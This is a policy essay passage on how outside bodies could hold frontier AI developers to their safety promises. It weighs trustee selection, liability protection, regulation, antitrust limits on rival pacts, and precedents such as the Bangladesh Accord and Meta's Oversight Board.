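**Users** are the obvious candidates because they are numerous and know the products. A developer can at least consult them. Anthropic asked 81,000 users of its Claude models in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its 2026 Public Benefit Report, and many wanted more time for life outside work. Such users might well vote to get a more capable model sooner. They would also have trouble judging whether a security test had been adequate.

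Verifying voters would be another problem. ICANN let registered internet users elect five of its directors online in 2000 and has not done so since. A developer today would also have to keep out fake accounts, which its own products could help create. A vote limited to users would leave out the bystanders whom Anthropic created the trust to protect.

**Employees** are easy to identify and know far more than any outsider. But many own shares in their employer, so a delay that protects the public can cost them money. They may also side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they used their power to restore him. Those staff may have had good reasons, given how little the board told them, but a safety body that needed the support of a majority of the staff would probably have lost that dispute.

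Letting employees start a removal would be safer than letting them decide it. A secret petition with, say, 50 signatures could oblige the trust to investigate and publish an answer. Staff who had seen the developer break a promise could seek an investigation without having to convince colleagues who want to protect the value of their shares.

**Scientists** could judge technical evidence better than most users or campaigners, but many of the best-informed AI researchers work for the developers, take their money or may want a job with them. Experts from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or nuclear plant safety, would have less of a conflict of interest, though they would need time to learn the subject. National academies of science could nominate people, so that at least the developer wouldn't choose them.

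Scientists also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A panel of them could still agree on whether a company had run the tests it promised, but would be much less likely to agree on whether a board deserved dismissal for the risk it had accepted.

**Civil society groups** are the most independent of the four and the most likely to complain. The Midas Project noticed the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex after OpenAI's own procedures had allowed the release. But these groups represent their members and donors, not the whole public, and someone has to decide which of them qualify. Some also want developers to stop altogether. Public Citizen has joined a lawsuit to block more advanced models, and might vote to remove any board that kept building them. That position is legitimate, but a company can't be expected to give groups that hold it a deciding vote.

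None of these groups should be able to remove a board by itself. It would be better to let them choose some of the trustees. For example, employees could elect one trustee by secret ballot, national academies could nominate another, a group of civil society organisations could pick a third, and the existing trustees could fill the last two seats. Removing a director would take three of the five trustees' votes, so any one group would have to persuade at least two trustees it had not chosen.

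The trustees could still meet in private, see secret evidence and act within days. They would need long, fixed terms, because a trustee who needs colleagues' approval every year has a reason to please them. Arguments about which organisations count as civil society might take years, as such arguments do at ICANN. A developer could let one outside group fill one seat before those arguments are settled. Anthropic's trust, for example, had a vacancy when the company went public.

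## Why would a developer agree to be bound, and what would keep it bound?

ICANN accepted stronger outside review because it wanted independence from the US government. AI developers already have that independence, since they don't need the Commerce Department's permission to release a model. Somebody would have to offer them something else in exchange for accepting outside review.

A developer would also risk more than ICANN did, because it has competitors. When Anthropic narrowed its promise to hold back unsafe models in February 2026, its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. A company that accepts a binding panel bears the losses from every delay itself, while the public and even its rivals share the benefits of its caution.

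### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball's proposal offers developers protection from liability. A legislature would create a commission to license several private overseers. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the law of wrongful injury, over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The victim of a fraud committed with a certified model could still sue the fraudster.

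The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the overseer could withdraw it from one that broke the standards. The commission could also revoke an overseer's licence, which would end protection for every developer that overseer had certified. Ball hopes this would deter developers from choosing the most lenient overseer. But if one overseer had certified half the industry, the commission might hesitate to end protection for all those developers at once.

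The value of the offer depends on how much liability it removes. Ball thinks tort law probably already applies to developers for some harms, but most tort cases are dismissed or settled, and the awards in the rest vary enormously. A developer would therefore mainly gain certainty. A developer that expects courts to blame users for their own crimes has little reason to join, so a state that wanted the scheme to succeed might first have to make its liability law stricter.

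This incentive would deprive victims of a possible claim. Ball suggests milder versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. That limit would suit safety frameworks well, because they mostly address catastrophes, and developers would still face lawsuits over those.

Ball would also leave developers liable for harm from their own use of their models, so OpenAI could not have used the protection against a claim over the Hugging Face breach. An overseer could still set standards for internal testing, because a developer that failed to meet them would risk losing its protection against misuse claims.

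ICANN got similar protection from lawsuits by contract, because its applicants promised not to sue. Bystanders don't sign such a contract with a developer, so only a legislature could give the developer the protection Ball proposes.

### Customers, investors and insurers

A large customer, such as a bank or a hospital group, could refuse to buy from a developer that had not accepted outside review. But most customers care more about price, reliability and the safety of their own data than about risks to the public. Some customers may punish a developer for its principles. Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US Defense Department classified the company as a "supply chain risk". According to Just Security, some commentators saw this as political retaliation.

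Investors have most influence when a company needs their money, so they could make an arbitration clause a condition of a funding round. But Anthropic has already listed its shares, and its public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Investors may have a financial reason to want accountability, since a study of 52 listed US companies found steadier share prices at those with formal accountability structures for risks to society. However, steadier companies may just be more likely to build such structures.

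Insurers could inspect a developer and, if it broke its promises, charge it more or refuse to cover it. Ball describes how unpredictable liability in the 1980s made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment. An AI catastrophe would be even harder to price because insurers have no past claims to go on. Insurers are more likely to influence how developers handle ordinary harms, such as fraud or faulty advice, than how they handle the extreme risks that safety frameworks cover.

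### The threat of regulation

A company may accept private oversight to avoid something worse from the government. For example, a bipartisan congressional bill from June 2026 would make developers undergo audits by government-licensed "independent verification organizations", with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These organisations resemble Ball's overseers, but developers could not opt out. Some in the industry objected to the audits.

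The threat was not very strong by the end of the year. In September, sources told Semafor's Ashley Gold that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only viable option before 2027 (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). In December, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI, and President Trump had rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

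Calls for regulation are a further complication. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. A law like that would bind Anthropic's rivals too, so it would put Anthropic at less of a competitive disadvantage than a promise made alone. Only a company that opposes regulation might accept a private panel to avoid it, and that company would have a reason to drop the panel once the threat of regulation had passed.

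ICANN responded to the US government because the government had something specific to withhold. A government could try to gain similar influence over AI developers, for example by offering faster permits for data centres. Ball mentions a proposal to trade easier federal permits for stricter cybersecurity at large computing sites, and a government could also require outside review in exchange. But the government would lose much of its influence once it had granted the permit, so the permit would need conditions that lasted as long as the data centre.

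### A pact among rivals

If all the leading developers accepted the same limits at the same time, none would have to fear falling behind the others. Many people in the industry want something like this. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan Amodei published on 12 September, which included common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

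Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products. They alleged that the leaders had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

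The subscribers object to competitors agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. An essay and some approving replies look like weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit will make company lawyers nervous because it treats public support for a rival's safety proposal as part of a conspiracy.

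US courts treat some agreements between competitors to produce less as illegal in themselves, without considering whether they did any good. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a coordinated delay in releasing models could fall into this category. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits and harms to competition, but public safety tends to be a weak justification there too.

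The leading precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman thought companies could start work without one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration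 accused the companies of trying to keep out competitors.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Just Security article on antitrust argues that guidance can't stop private plaintiffs from suing and that official opinions on individual plans often take months. Its authors are not neutral, since they contributed to a bill that would create an exemption, but the subscribers' lawsuit shows that they are right about private plaintiffs.

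The bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July with Google's support. It would let competitors agree to delay training or releasing AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce certain serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The main safeguards are:

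- The companies must first give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.
- A court can still stop the agreement if the government shows that it would probably increase the risks overall.

The bill would legalize a pact without forcing anyone to keep it. It would also bar the government from publishing the companies' notices. Unless the companies released the terms themselves, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had broken them.

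Developers could probably reduce the antitrust risk by agreeing on who will judge their compliance but not on how fast to develop AI. Each would keep its own safety framework and sign its own contract with the same panel. If the panel ordered one of them to halt a release, it would be enforcing that company's own promise. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The risk would grow if companies signed only on condition that their rivals did, or if the panel began to coordinate their pauses.

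Under this kind of pact, every company would face the same penalty for breaking a promise. Some competitive pressure would remain, because a company with a strict framework would still give up more than one with a vague framework.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Competing companies have accepted binding safety obligations before. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, dozens of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with the international union federations IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

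The Accord's engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards, and the Accord published the results. Each factory then had to follow a repair plan with deadlines. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work, for example by paying more for orders or arranging loans. If a factory refused to make repairs despite warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

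Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration and enforce the award in national courts. As parties to the contract, the unions could bring a case about a missed repair without having to show that a building had already collapsed. ICANN's rules deny most people that kind of standing.

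The unions brought cases in 2016 against two brands, whose names the arbitrators kept confidential. The unions alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers complete repairs on time and had not helped enough with the cost. The tribunal decided in 2017 that it could hear the claims, but both brands settled before it ruled on whether they had broken the Accord. The terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are secret. In the second, a month later, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million going to repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund to support workers.

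The money from that settlement went towards fixing the problem the unions had complained about, a remedy Namecheap never got from ICANN. But the secrecy protected the brands from embarrassment, and no ruling exists to guide later cases.

By the end of the five years, the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many had missed their original deadlines. It is hard to say how much the arbitration clause contributed. A rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which included Walmart and Gap, did not let unions take its members to arbitration, yet it reported about 93% of repairs complete when it closed at the end of 2018. The Alliance covered fewer factories and ran slightly longer. Both schemes inspected buildings and cut off suppliers that refused to cooperate, and these shared features may explain most of the repairs.

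The Accord also shows how much a binding promise can depend on timing. The brands signed while the disaster was in the news and people were finding their labels in the rubble. AI developers have had alarming incidents but nothing comparable. They would also be promising something harder. A brand could keep selling clothes while a factory installed fire doors, but a developer might have to stop selling its newest product.

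### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's 21 members can order the company to restore or remove a post, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. In one recent case, Meta took down a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, then restored it when the Board overturned the decision.

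The Board can only advise Meta on its policies. By the Board's count, it had made more than 300 recommendations by the end of 2025, and Meta had implemented or reported progress on about three-quarters of them. That is a respectable figure, although reported progress can fall short of implementation. In 2023 the Board told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

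Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already contributed. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. But Meta is still the only contributor, as one of the Board's founding members acknowledges in Just Security, so the Board will eventually need Meta to pay again. The founding member believes that relying on Meta has not compromised the Board's independence, but would prefer an industry-wide fund.

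The Board already deals with some AI issues. In 2024 it criticised Meta's policy on manipulated media after reviewing an altered video of President Biden, and Meta responded by labelling a wider range of AI-generated content. It also ruled that year on sexual deepfakes of two public figures. More recently, Meta announced plans to enforce its rules with more AI and fewer human contractors. The founding member worries that AI will misjudge humour and political criticism in languages with little training data. The Board can correct such mistakes about individual posts but can't make Meta rehire the contractors.

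A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board calls it a blueprint for AI accountability but says it needs improvement. For instance, an AI oversight body should be able to anticipate risks, because reviewing cases after the harm is too slow. That change is sensible. But Meta's record is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a similar body, because halting a model could cost a developer a great deal, while restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing. Meta also kept the freedom to make the decisions that mattered most to its business without the Board. In January 2025, it ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful content without consulting the Board first.

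### If the developer wants to leave

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has accepted a panel whose decisions are binding. A year later a rival releases a better model, and Larkspur's directors want to drop their promise to get an outside review before each deployment. Several mechanisms could make that promise harder to drop.

**An amendment lock** would require an outside body to approve the change. ICANN's community used such a lock in 2024 to make the board narrow an amendment about grants, but Anthropic's safety framework has none. With a lock, Larkspur's directors would have to persuade that body, which might well agree if it feared the company would otherwise collapse.

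If the body refused, Larkspur could look for a way around it. A controlling shareholder might have enough votes to abolish the lock, so the lock should also cover amendments to itself. Larkspur could also train its next model in a new subsidiary that had never made the promise. The text would need to cover subsidiaries and any company that later acquired the model.

**A contract with outsiders** would stop Larkspur from changing the promise on its own. The Accord's main strength was that a brand could not release itself by publishing a new policy. But Larkspur could still break the contract and offer to pay damages, and an advocacy group that had lost no money might win very little in court. The contract should therefore let the panel order Larkspur to keep the promise, not just pay compensation, and let a court enforce that order.

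The agreement could also set in advance what Larkspur would pay for breaking a promise. A payment of $2.3 million, like the one in the second Bangladesh settlement, would not deter a company with billions in revenue. But US courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to any likely loss, so a payment large enough to deter Larkspur would be difficult to design. Larkspur could avoid some of that difficulty by depositing money with a third party, which would return it in stages as Larkspur kept its promises. A court might still treat a forfeited deposit as a penalty, though.

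The contract would also expire. The Accord expired after five years, and not every brand signed its successor. The Bangladeshi government and factory owners, who had never been parties to the Accord, then pressed for local control, and in 2020 a Bangladeshi organisation took over the inspections. Unless its contract renewed automatically, Larkspur could wait for it to end.

**Independent funding** would stop Larkspur from cutting off the panel's money. If Larkspur had paid five years' funding in advance into a trust like Meta's, the panel could finish its cases and publish its findings even after a quarrel. But funding doesn't give a panel access to test results or the power to halt a model, so it protects the panel only if a contract has already granted those powers.

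**A notice period** would keep Larkspur's old promise in force for, say, a year after it announced it was leaving. This would give employees, customers and lawmakers time to react. California's law on safety frameworks requires no such notice. A year would cover several models at the current rate of release, so Larkspur could not escape a review of its newest model by resigning the day before launch.

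The notice period would hurt Larkspur most when a rival had just overtaken it. Its directors would foresee this, so a longer period would make them less likely to sign. The agreement could let the panel suspend a promise early if Larkspur proves that a competitor has released a comparable model without the same safeguard. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, but OpenAI decides for itself when it applies. With the panel deciding, Larkspur could sign without risking its business on rivals keeping the same safeguards. But if every developer had this exception, one competitor's release of a model without the safeguard could be grounds for suspending the promise for all of them.
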